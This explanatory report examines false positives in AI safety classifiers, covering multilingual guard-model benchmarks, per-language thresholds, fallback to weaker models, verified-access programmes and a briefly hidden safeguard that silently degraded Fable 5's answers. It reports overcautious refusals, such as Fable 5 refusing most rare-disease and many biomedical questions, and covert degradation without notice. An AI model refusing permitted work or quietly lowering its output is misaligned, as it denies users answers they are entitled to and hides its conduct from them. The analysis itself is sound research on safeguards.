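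The texts are test cases from HateCheck and its multilingual counterpart, written or checked by native-speaking experts. The harmless cases, roughly 900 per language, resemble hate speech. The speaker may quote an insult to condemn it, deny a hateful statement, or swear at nobody in particular. The hateful cases, about 140 per language, contain no slurs, swear words or open insults. A system that relies on vocabulary therefore tends to get both kinds wrong.

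In each cell, the first number is the percentage of harmless cases flagged and the second is the percentage of hateful cases missed.

| Language | Keyword list | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53 / 61 | 52 / 42 | 41 / 15 | 26 / 9 | 61 / 1 |
| Mandarin | 42 / 54 | 62 / 19 | 40 / 28 | 23 / 24 | 61 / 6 |
| Spanish | 37 / 63 | 56 / 29 | 49 / 19 | 31 / 9 | 64 / 4 |
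| Italian | 33 / 75 | 47 / 39 | 49 / 24 | 26 / 11 | 59 / 1 |
| Dutch | 31 / 67 | 39 / 37 | 46 / 26 | 25 / 10 | 59 / 2 |
| German | 31 / 83 | 52 / 40 | 50 / 33 | 31 / 16 | 65 / 6 |
| Portuguese | 29 / 75 | 58 / 25 | 44 / 28 | 26 / 12 | 64 / 4 |
| French | 21 / 74 | 42 / 54 | 42 / 25 | 30 / 12 | 63 / 5 |
| Polish | 14 / 85 | 41 / 46 | 44 / 42 | 31 / 19 | 64 / 3 |
| Arabic | 4 / 100 | 44 / 52 | 43 / 50 | 29 / 63 | 69 / 16 |
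| Hindi (romanised) | 0 / 100 | 58 / 19 | 23 / 72 | 20 / 77 | 57 / 40 |

PolyGuard flagged 57% to 69% of the harmless cases, and the larger Qwen3Guard flagged 20% to 31%. Part of that difference arises because the team used Qwen3Guard's loose setting, which lets "controversial" texts pass. Under the strict setting, the smaller Qwen3Guard would have flagged 78% to 85% of the harmless cases in ten of the languages.

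The test uses Hindi written in Latin letters, as many people write it online. All three guard models flagged fewer harmless cases and missed more hate in it than in any other language, so looking only at false alarms would make them appear to serve Hindi speakers best.

In English, the larger Qwen3Guard flagged 26% of the harmless cases and 91% of the hateful ones. In romanised Hindi, it flagged 20% and 23%, so its verdict barely depended on whether the text was hateful. PolyGuard did no better, flagging 57% of the harmless Hindi cases and 60% of the hateful ones.

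Sabadin and colleagues also measured how well each system ranks the texts, using the AUC, which is the chance that a hateful case gets a higher score than a harmless one (0.5 for guessing). The threshold doesn't affect the AUC, so a low value means no threshold will separate the two kinds of text well. For comparison, the last column gives the average of the shares of hateful and harmless cases that individual native speakers labelled correctly.

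| Language | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| French | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Seven others | 0.56–0.63 | 0.59–0.67 | 0.77–0.84 | 0.77–0.85 | 0.85–0.96 |
| Arabic | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi (romanised) | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The keyword list did about as well as guessing in every language. Native speakers had little trouble with the Arabic and Hindi cases, so the texts were clear enough. The exception is French, where native speakers called 55% of the supposedly harmless cases hateful, so many of the false alarms are debatable.

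Sabadin and colleagues single out Arabic as the language in which PolyGuard both misses the most hate and raises the most false alarms. The evidence for missed hate is good, but the evidence for false alarms is weak. PolyGuard's highest and lowest false-alarm rates across languages differ by 12.3 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of about 12.6. The larger Qwen3Guard's false-alarm rates don't differ by more than chance either. For both models, the clear differences between languages are in missed hate.

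None of these percentages applies to everyday messages. The test cases are deliberately hard, and developers built the guard models to judge requests to an AI assistant, not hateful posts. Many cases are variations on a template, with only about 20 templates per language for the hateful ones. The test also includes no language with very little training text, so it probably understates the worst gaps. The three authors have a commercial interest, since two founded Tuteliq, which develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online, and the third advises it. Their paper argues for the kind of system Tuteliq develops, though they tested none of its products and published their code and results.

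### Scores that shift under a fixed threshold

The toxicity classifier gave harmless French texts a typical score of 0.03 and harmless Portuguese texts a typical score of 0.83. At a threshold of 0.5 for both languages, it flagged 58% of the harmless texts in Portuguese and 42% in French, and it missed 25% of the hateful texts in Portuguese and 54% in French. It did poorly at ranking hateful texts above harmless ones in both languages. Whether speakers of a language got more false alarms or more missed hate depended mainly on how high the classifier's scores tended to be in that language.

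The same trade-off appears across all eleven languages, with this classifier generally missing less hate where it flagged more harmless text. Gaps in its training data don't predict whether a language gets more false alarms or more missed hate. Portuguese, Dutch and Polish are all absent from its listed training languages, yet it flagged far more harmless cases in Portuguese than in the other two.

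Scores can change with the language even when a model classifies the text correctly. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied three commercial services that sort messages into categories and give each category a probability. One service correctly classified a question about the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30. The study tested 1,000 messages in 51 languages with a threshold of 0.9. Among messages that a service classified correctly in both English and another language, the English version passed the threshold 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often on average.

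These services aren't safety classifiers, but a safety classifier with similar uncertainty would give many texts in that language middling scores. It would miss harmful text if its threshold were high and block harmless text if its threshold were low. Anthropic's safety margin amounts to a low threshold.

### Romanised and mixed script

The Hindi results can't show whether the guard models' errors came from Hindi itself or from its being written in Latin letters. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) separated the two for Bangla, which about 250 million people speak. It tested 2,049 prompts, each written in Bangla script, in Latin letters, and with about 40% of the words replaced by English, Hindi or Urdu ones. The table gives the share of harmful or offensive prompts that each guard model passed as safe. It includes IndicGuard, which was trained partly on culturally adapted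 examples (*IndicGuard*, 2026), and Kabir and colleagues' own model, BanglaShield.

| Guard model | Bangla script | Mixed languages | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
| BanglaShield | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

Rewriting the same text in Latin letters roughly doubled the amount of harmful text that IndicGuard and PolyGuard missed, while mixing in words from other languages made little difference. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly less in Latin letters. It may have detected harmful text better, or it may have flagged more text of every kind. The comparison doesn't give the guard models' false-positive rates, which are needed to tell these explanations apart. A translation model produced the romanised text, so its spelling may be more regular than the spellings people use.

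Developers can create this blind spot unintentionally. HaloGuard's developers told their translation models to write Hindi in its own script, "never Romanized Hinglish", and they acknowledge that HaloGuard only partly covers mixed-language prompts.

### Separate thresholds for each language

If a classifier's scores run too high in one language, the obvious correction is a higher threshold for that language. A developer who only wants to equalise false alarms needs only harmless text to set it. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) uses this approach to detect toxicity that a translation system has added. The team measured the detector's usual scores on professionally written harmless sentences in each language and set separate thresholds for different language pairs, aiming to flag about 5% of harmless translations.

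Such a threshold fixes the false-positive rate, but the miss rate still depends on how well the classifier separates hateful text from harmless text. Raising the Portuguese threshold in Sabadin and colleagues' experiment would cause fewer false alarms but let more hate through. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard rank romanised Hindi texts so poorly that catching most of the hate would mean flagging most of the harmless text too.

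Setting a separate threshold for each language has produced modest benefits in tests. In *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026), tuning thresholds for English, Spanish and Italian usually raised a text classifier's F1 score by 2 to 5 points, but that score doesn't show which kind of error fell. Yao and colleagues fitted a threshold to each language so that at most 5% of automatic decisions would be wrong. On new messages, about half of these thresholds missed the target, and the share of messages the services handled automatically was still 17 to 19 percentage points higher for English than the average for other languages.

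Developers also need labelled examples in every language. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) found that a threshold chosen on 1,000 English examples did not maintain its intended accuracy in other languages. Using a stricter statistical test, Yao and colleagues needed at least 300 examples per language to approve a threshold in more than half of cases, and this worked on only two of the three services. To control missed harm, the developer of a safety classifier would also have to collect enough harmful examples in each language.

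A classifier that interprets text better can catch more toxic comments without flagging more harmless ones, which moving its threshold can't do. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) compares two ways of adjusting a language model that detects toxic comments. With the best one-line change to its instructions, the model caught 76% of toxic Amharic comments and flagged 30% of harmless ones. With instructions from an automatic optimiser, it caught 85% of the toxic comments and flagged 29% of the harmless ones.

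### Translating into English first

A developer can also translate each message into English and classify the translation. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, tested this for toxic text in 17 languages. The best combination of translator and English classifier ranked texts better than the best classifier working in the original language in 13 of 16 languages. That comparison left out classifiers trained on texts from the same collection as the test. Where such a classifier existed, translation did better in only three of seven languages.

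Translation helped most in languages with plenty of text and good translation systems, and least in the languages whose speakers most need help. A better ranking of messages lets a developer reduce missed harm without adding false alarms, but the study doesn't report the rate of either at a chosen threshold. Some language models also refused to translate toxic messages. Training a model specifically for translation largely stopped the refusals, but it sometimes made toxicity detection worse in languages with little text.

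Yao and colleagues found that translation cut the English advantage in passing the 0.9 score threshold from between 8.6 and 11.7 points to between 0.8 and 1.4. In some languages, however, a larger share of the messages that passed were misclassified. On one service, the error rate among Swahili messages handled automatically rose from 5.8% to 7.1%.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggested translation and separate thresholds as remedies for guards on AI agents but tested neither. With translation, a guard's accuracy would also depend on the translator, since reclaimed slurs and friendly insults often have no English equivalent.

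### Larger models and better training data

A larger guard model helps in most languages, but not necessarily in those where the smaller one performs worst. In Sabadin and colleagues' experiment, the average AUC over nine languages was 0.65 for the smaller Qwen3Guard and 0.81 for the larger one. In the other two languages, the larger model brought little or no improvement: AUC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in romanised Hindi. The larger model missed less hate in the nine languages but more in Arabic and romanised Hindi.

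HaloGuard's results are similar. Moving from the smaller model to the larger one cut English false alarms from 22.1% to 16.1% without increasing misses. In the Indic group, it cut false alarms from 68.5% to 60.7% but raised misses from 5.8% to 9.3%. Among Demirkiran and Ernstberger's agent guards, size seemed to affect the kind of error. When the user's request was in another language, every clear increase in missed attacks occurred in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while open models with 12 to 30 billion tended to block more harmless actions.

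Training data in the right language can make a larger difference. *CultureGuard* (2025) reports that adding multilingual training data to the same model raised its average score from 64.2 to 81.7, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The evidence for using data originally written in the target language is less direct. In Meta's study, classifiers trained on human-written posts from the same collection as the test usually did at least as well as translation, but they had also learned that collection's topics and labelling habits.

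BanglaShield has only 237 million parameters. After training on all three written forms, it missed about 1% or less of harmful or offensive prompts in each. Llama 4 Maverick, a general model with 400 billion parameters, missed 50% in Bangla script and 61% in Latin letters. But most of BanglaShield's harmless test prompts were product complaints that Kabir and colleagues had turned into customer-service requests with templates. The general models they tested wrongly flagged only 0.8% of the harmless prompts, so these were easy to recognise as harmless. It remains unknown how often BanglaShield would flag a Bangla speaker's harmless question about medicines or weapons.

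## What a wrongly blocked user loses

The false-positive rate alone doesn't measure the burden on a user, which also depends on how much they lose each time they are wrongly blocked. In an invented example, a classifier wrongly blocks 5% of a company's requests, and each time the company's software gets an answer from another model in 30 seconds. The company loses an average of 1.5 seconds per request. A student who is wrongly blocked on only 1% of requests, but spends an hour finding each answer elsewhere, loses an average of 36 seconds per request, or 24 times as much.

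The cost depends heavily on what happens after the flag:

| What follows a flag | Where it has happened | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Outright refusal | Anthropic's API, by default | No answer, and usually a category such as "bio" |
| Visible fallback | Anthropic's apps, and the API if the developer sets it up | A weaker model's answer, and a record of the switch |
| Hidden loss of quality | Fable 5, for some AI-development requests, June 2026 | A worse answer and no notice |
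| Error message | Claude Code, in an outside test in June 2026 | No answer, and possibly a halted job |

### Developers have to switch fallback on

In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic promised that Opus 4.8 would automatically answer flagged requests and that users would always be told, calling this "a far better experience than an outright refusal". The company's own apps work this way, but the API blocks flagged requests by default, as Anthropic explained in the Fable 5 system card. Developers must still opt in to automatic fallback, according to Anthropic's current documentation.

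This probably explains why Okonkwo and colleagues saw no fallback answers in their biomedical study. Fable 5 refused 1,945 questions across their benchmarks, and Fable 5 was listed as the responding model in the API's records every time. The team treated the model name as only a rough signal, but they don't mention switching fallback on when they describe their method.

Falling back to Opus 4.8 would have recovered most of the answers lost to refusals. Fable 5 missed 258 MedQA questions, refusing 222 and answering 36 incorrectly. Opus 4.8 correctly answered at least 215 of the 258. Even if those included all 36 that Fable 5 answered incorrectly, at least 179 were questions Fable 5 had refused. Passing the refused questions to Opus 4.8 would have raised Fable 5's score from 79.7% to at least 93.8%.

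Developers who want automatic fallback can't always have it. According to *Fallbacks*, the documentation for a testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute, the tool ignores the fallback setting when it reaches Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. If the fallback model is overloaded, the user still gets a refusal.

### What fallback costs

Each Mythos model is a Fable model with looser safeguards, so the difference between their scores gives an estimate of how much the safeguards lower performance. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 difficult command-line tasks in areas such as computational biology and physics simulation. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on it, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, and Opus 5 scored 52.3%. The 95% interval for the 5.1-point gap between Mythos and Fable runs from about 0 to 10 points.

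That gap is an average over all runs, including those the classifiers never interrupted, so it understates the loss in the runs that fell back. Anthropic doesn't say how many runs fell back. Their average loss would be about 25 points if they made up a fifth of all runs, and about 8.5 points if they made up three-fifths.

Anthropic does report the share for an older version of the test, Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Fable 5 fell back in 20.9% of runs and scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5. Dividing the 3.7-point gap by 0.209 gives a loss of about 18 points per diverted run, more than three times the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on the whole test. Perhaps the classifiers diverted the tasks on which the newer model had the biggest advantage. Taking over a half-finished job may also be hard, since Opus models in the current API can't read Fable 5.1's earlier reasoning. But chance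 could explain much of the difference. With 445 runs per model, the true loss per diverted run could be anything from zero to almost 40 points.

These scores don't isolate what users lose to wrong blocks, because Anthropic may have meant to block some of the diverted tasks. They also leave out the time it takes a user to notice the switch and check the weaker model's work.

For someone whose requests nearly all fall back, the gap between the two models is a better guide:

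| Test | Newer model | Possible fallback model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional (medicine), June | Mythos 5: 66.0% | Opus 4.8: 56.9% | 9.1 points |
| BioMysteryBench (biology), hard questions, June | Mythos 5: 46.1% | Opus 4.8: 40.0% | 6.1 points |
| HealthBench Professional, September | Fable 5.1: 62.1% | Opus 5: 59.8% | 2.3 points |
| Terminal-Bench-Science, September | Fable 5.1: 52.6% | Opus 5: 29.0% | 23.6 points |

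By September, a clinician asking medical questions would have lost little from fallback, but for a scientist with long computational tasks, nearly half of those that would have succeeded could have failed. However, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% with its safeguards on, so the classifiers can't have diverted most of the tasks in that test.

A user can lose far more from an outright refusal. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score by about 38 points. When Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, the score that *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports was only about one point below the 94.1% that Mythos 5 got in Anthropic's own tests.

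One flag can also affect many requests. After an API conversation falls back to the weaker model, later requests that allow fallback go straight to that model for about an hour. If the classifier wrongly flags the tenth of 50 requests, the weaker model may answer that request and the 40 after it.

### Automated jobs

A person who gets a refusal can try something else at once, but an automated job may stop or continue with a gap in its results. In seconds0.pages.dev's June test of exam questions, Claude Code returned an error for each blocked question instead of falling back. The author warned that one such error could halt a larger job in which one AI agent delegates work to others. The test ran each question separately, so it didn't show this. But Anthropic tells developers to set up fallback separately for each subordinate agent, because the setting doesn't carry over.

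Batch jobs, in which a developer submits many requests for later processing, have no automatic fallback. Fable 5 refused 20% of Okonkwo and colleagues' questions about research abstracts. At that rate, a laboratory that submitted 10,000 similar questions in a batch would have had about 2,000 refused. The laboratory might not have noticed at first, because the API marks refused items as "succeeded".

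Anthropic tells developers to discard any answer that a classifier blocks partway through, although they still pay for the part already generated. It also advises them to reset the conversation's context automatically after a refusal, so the user may have to explain the task again.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguards

In the first days after Fable 5's launch on June 9, 2026, some people using it for AI development could get worse answers without knowing why. Anthropic used classifiers to detect requests about building frontier language models, such as designing large-scale training systems or specialised chips. It said it worried about speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. When a classifier flagged a request, the system weakened the model's abilities while it answered. Early prototypes had made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly. There seems to be no public measurement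 of how much worse the launched version made the answers.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" soon after the policy appeared in the system card. Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day. It said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would give a reason for each refusal.

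*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to develop because people can probe it to find out what gets past, so it has to be robust. The company said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and so release the model quickly with "very few false positives". It conceded that hiding the safeguard was "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

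The reasoning about false positives is plausible, because a safeguard needs less of a safety margin if users don't know when they have triggered it. But hiding the safeguard also made each false positive much more harmful. A researcher who got a degraded answer wouldn't have known to rephrase the question, switch models or report the mistake, and might have spent days looking for a bug in their own code. Users also couldn't complain about blocks they didn't notice, so nobody outside Anthropic could check that false positives were rare.

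The safeguard is now visible, but harmless machine-learning work can still trigger it, according to the current documentation. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

OpenAI also reroutes flagged requests to weaker models, though with GPT-5.6 it may let users wait for a safety check instead. Users who turn off automatic switching in Anthropic's apps presumably get a refusal. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published scores for ordinary work with and without rerouting, so it isn't possible to say which company's users lose more.

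### Reporting a mistake

Blocked users learn little about what went wrong. The API gives only a category and a short explanation, such as "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." Neither identifies the passage that triggered the classifier, so someone who attached a long document has to guess which part it was.

Anthropic's help page for Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that blocked users rephrase the message, explain its legitimate purpose, switch to an older model or send feedback, which the company says helps it make the filters more accurate. The page doesn't describe an appeal or say whether a person reads each report, whether the user will get a reply, or which languages users can write in. The current developer documentation comes closer to offering individual help, but only for requests blocked as attempts to extract the model's reasoning. If such a request still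 fails after rewording, the developer can contact support and quote the request's ID.

Anthropic also keeps Fable traffic for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false positives, so its staff could study wrong blocks that nobody reported. This may improve a later version of the classifier, but the blocked user still doesn't get an answer.

Rephrasing often fails too, as it did for about nine in ten of the refused rare-disease cases that Okonkwo and colleagues reworded. Failed attempts can also cost money. In June, Anthropic didn't charge API users for requests it refused before producing any output, but it later began charging for blocked biology requests to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. A short question costs almost nothing, but at Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a refused question with 100,000 tokens of attached research papers would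 cost $1, and so would each reworded version.

If Anthropic relies partly on user reports to find false positives, it will probably learn most about the users who complain most. Programmers already file public reports on GitHub, but a patient who asks in Swahili about a blood test may not know that reporting is possible. This is an inference, since Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a breakdown of its reports by profession or language.

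### Who can absorb a block

Nobody seems to have measured how often blocked users switch to another model, give up or lose work, and there are only a few individual accounts. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards. His account is plausible, though his company benefits when customers spread their work across several models. In July, Hugging Face staff moved their blocked log analysis to a model on their own computers, which took hardware and expertise that most users don't have.

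A student with one subscription probably has fewer options, although the loss depends on the product. In Anthropic's own app, the student would usually get the weaker model's answer, which is good enough for most school biology. In a tutoring app built on the API, the same question might get no answer unless the developer had set up fallback, which the student couldn't change. The student could still try another company's free assistant. A hospital doctor might not have that option if the hospital has approved only one AI supplier for patient data.

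## Looser filters for verified users

A developer can spare specialists many false positives by checking who they are and giving them a less restrictive classifier, usually without changing the assistant. Anthropic gives vetted users Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with safeguards that allow more work in cybersecurity or the life sciences. The company checks users once, outside the conversation, so their access doesn't depend on what they say about themselves in a prompt.

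A developer that sets its blocking threshold by weighing the harm of wrong blocks against the harm of missed misuse has two reasons to block verified users less. Their requests are less likely to be harmful than the same requests from unverified users, and wrongly blocking them probably does more harm. Anthropic and OpenAI both run verified-access programmes for cybersecurity and for biology.

### Cybersecurity programmes

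Anthropic started its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026 with a single level of access. Since October it has had three, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes in detail:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | authorised penetration testing, exploit development | authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
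| Who can apply | organisations and individuals | organisations | organisations |
| Maximum number of users | no default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | two days | two weeks | none |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. Every applicant must describe their security work. For Red Team Access, an organisation must also run background checks, control the devices its testers use and supply evidence of expertise, such as professional certifications. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access.

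All three tiers still prohibit extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. The programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so a verified security researcher who asks about a virus gets the same biology classifier as everyone else. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may still block some permitted security work. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a false-positive rate for verified users, so outsiders can't tell how many wrong blocks verification prevents.

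AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. In late 2026, however, Red Team reviews were taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

OpenAI's slightly older programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, and OpenAI later added higher tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. In April, TestingCatalog reported that OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those are planned numbers, and there doesn't seem to be a public count of how many people have joined.

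When GPT-5.5 was its main model, OpenAI had two levels of access above the default. The first used the same model but blocked fewer requests for defensive work, such as analyzing malware and checking that a patch works. The second provided a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for penetration testing and similar work. OpenAI needs a separate model because the ordinary assistant refuses nearly all advanced offensive requests even without the cyber classifiers, according to the company's later figures for GPT-5.6.

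Both individuals and organisations can apply to OpenAI. One criterion is "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which probably favours people already established in the field.

Identity checks can also go wrong. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher at a large company describes passing the programme's identity check and then being told that their identity couldn't be verified or their account was ineligible. Anthropic had approved the same person instantly. OpenAI's support staff reportedly said they couldn't escalate the case. One complaint doesn't establish an error rate, but a specialist whom the programme wrongly rejects still faces all the false positives that verification was supposed to remove.

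### Biology programmes

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets vetted life scientists use several Claude models, including Mythos, with looser biology safeguards. All other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September 2026. By November, researchers could apply for access to Mythos 5.2. In July, Anthropic had also told applicants for its rare-disease research grants that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions.

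OpenAI's equivalent, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is more selective. It is for "select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI". The company considers their biosafety, their security and what they plan to do. Its models give approved institutions more detailed answers on dual-use topics but still block anything associated with weaponisation. Institutions apply through their OpenAI account representative, which effectively excludes anyone without one.

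A second route, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, is open to more organisations. It lets those without an existing contract apply under OpenAI's standard terms. Permitted uses include vaccine development, clinical work and "institutionally supervised scientific education". The applicant must be affiliated with the organisation and authorised to act for it, and the research must fit the organisation's mission. OpenAI has a separate application for GPT-Rosalind, one of its most capable biology models.

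On the form, organisations also confirm that they have policies on misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. They must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover OpenAI's costs if a breach of the terms leads to a claim by someone else. A pharmaceutical company probably has most of these arrangements already, but a four-person laboratory may have to create them.

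### Who is left out

Verification reduces the unevenness mainly for people whose employers can vouch for them, though both companies' cyber programmes also accept individuals. Anthropic's is open to independent researchers, volunteers who maintain open-source software and people who hunt bugs for rewards, but only if they have a paid plan.

Freelance security workers get limited benefit from verification because the default approval covers bug hunting and work on the user's own systems, but not the client work that many freelancers do for a living. Client work requires a separate approval, and the application has to name a company officer who signs off on it. OpenAI is stricter and bars verified users from using their access in products or workflows that serve customers.

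Freelance penetration testers face a further obstacle because Anthropic allows that work only at the Red Team level, which isn't open to individuals. A small firm can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs at least two certified testers and can document recent work. A tester who works alone can't meet the staffing requirement. Their firm could still qualify if it has recently received public credit for discovering a vulnerability, but it would also need the background checks and other controls.

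Students depend heavily on their universities for verified access. A university can apply for cyber access, and OpenAI's biology programme can cover supervised teaching. A student who is learning alone, or whose university hasn't applied, could apply for Defense Access as an individual on a paid plan, but they would have to describe their security work, and a beginner may not have any. Most biology students shouldn't need verification at all, because elementary questions are harmless whoever asks them. A classifier that blocks a question about natural selection needs fixing for everyone, including users who can't verify their identity.

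Much the same is true of clinicians. A family doctor with two colleagues is unlikely to have someone in charge of insider threats, and Anthropic designed its life-science programme for professional research and development rather than patient care. If the ordinary version of Fable wrongly blocks a question about a metabolic disorder, the remedy is a more accurate classifier, because registering every doctor in the world would take a great deal of work.

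#### People outside the United States

In September 2026, Anthropic made Mythos 5.1 available only to a set of US organisations, while working with the US government to extend access at home and abroad. On its November page for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic refers to "a set of vetted organizations" without limiting them to the US. Some foreign organisations already had access to earlier models through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending important software. The company had expanded the programme to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. Glasswing members are moving into the Specialized Access tier without a new review for current models.

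Other foreign applicants may still find it harder to get in. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which doesn't name any countries, the company considers an organisation's legal environment, the risk that someone could divert the model's capabilities, and the risk that someone could compel access. Anthropic could therefore reject a hospital's security team because of the hospital's location, even if everyone on the team is honest and well qualified. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

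Verification can also protect some users' access. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. If it had been able to check, it could have kept serving Americans, but everyone else would still have lost access. The suspension would have been less damaging overall but more unequal.

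#### Errors caused by language

None of these programmes makes a classifier better at telling harmful from harmless text in Amharic or romanised Hindi. A verified security analyst who writes in Turkish might be blocked less often because the looser classifier blocks less in every language. But if the classifier gives harmless Turkish text higher scores than harmless English text, verification won't change that.

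Most people affected by language errors, such as a Thai speaker asking for a recipe or someone writing in African American English, also have nothing relevant to verify, because they aren't seeking an exception as professionals. Novelists could perhaps prove their occupation, but neither company's programmes cover fiction. Businesses that run guard models such as Llama Guard decide for themselves whether to make exceptions for their users.

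### Why a credential doesn't settle intent

In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have helped develop biological weapons. The company could not always tell what the scientists intended. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, considers whether Anthropic had caught a weapons programme, and notes that it acted voluntarily because no law required it to block such research. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026), Anthropic has added stronger safeguards to its latest models to restrict biology research that could also help someone make a weapon.

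This is good evidence that a scientific career doesn't prove good intentions. A university address and a degree show where someone works and what they know, but not why they want to change a virus. A government with a weapons programme could easily supply both.

Scientists are also better able than most people to act on a dangerous answer. Suppose, using invented figures, that vetting makes a harmful request 100 times less likely, but an approved scientist with a laboratory is 100 times as likely to turn the answer into a weapon. The expected harm from answering is then the same as for an unvetted stranger, and the only reason to use a looser classifier is that wrong blocks hinder scientists more than other users. That may justify a looser classifier for routine protein design, but probably not for making a virus more transmissible. So it makes sense that OpenAI still blocks requests about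 weaponisation, even from approved institutions.

Five cases can't show how common such research is, though, unless we also know how many scientists use Claude. If hundreds of thousands do, almost all of them are doing ordinary work, and a programme that admits very few of them causes a great many wrong blocks for each dangerous project it stops.

The cases are probably a better argument for monitoring approved users than for stricter entry checks. If the scientists were who they appeared to be, they would have passed an identity check. A reviewer who could see a whole project develop would be more likely to notice something wrong. Both companies monitor approved users to some extent. Anthropic requires most members of its cyber programme to let it retain their data, and keeps traffic from Mythos models for 30 days by default. OpenAI says it will "continue to monitor closely for potential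 abuse" in its life-science programme.

Monitoring can also expose confidential information, because a penetration tester's prompts may describe unpatched flaws in a client's network, and a drug company's may describe its next product. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage that they control. Until then, it exempts some customers who already had an agreement not to retain data. An independent researcher is unlikely to have such an agreement and so gives up more privacy for the same access.

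### Telling the classifier who is asking

A developer could help more people by having the classifier use what users say about themselves or have asked before. This would be free for users and would reach students, small practices and freelancers in every country.

In the worked example with two groups of users, a developer who knew which users belonged to group B could cut that group's false-positive rate by more than two-thirds, though the classifier would miss more of B's harmful requests. Developers might want the information for this reason, but no current classifier is known to achieve such a reduction using stated professions.

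#### False claims

Any benefit from an unverified claim disappears once attackers learn about it. Suppose 60% of harmless virology questions come with a statement that the user is a biologist, but only 5% of harmful ones do. The statement then cuts the odds that a question is harmful to a twelfth. If all attackers start adding it, it instead raises those odds by two-thirds, and an honest biologist would do better to leave it out.

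Two studies offer little evidence that mentioning a job or authorisation makes current systems less likely to refuse. Stating their authorisation did not seem to help the students in Campbell and colleagues' study, and Fable 5 refused nearly all of Okonkwo and colleagues' rare-disease prompts even though the prompts mentioned a specialist physician. Neither study isolates the effect of such claims.

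A stated profession may even make false alarms more likely. Anthropic's classifiers also read stored memory and attached files, so they may already see a user's profession. If they react to the vocabulary of virology, a note that the user studies viruses could raise the score of an unrelated question. That might explain why a disease modeller's "hello!" triggered a fallback.

An account's history is harder to fake than a sentence in a prompt. Three years of questions about growing crops would be fairly good evidence that a question about plant toxins is harmless. But attackers can steal or buy old accounts, and a first-year student with a new account has no history. If the history included earlier blocks, one false positive could also raise the risk score of the user's next request, and the errors would fall even more heavily on the people who already get most of them.

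#### Stereotyping

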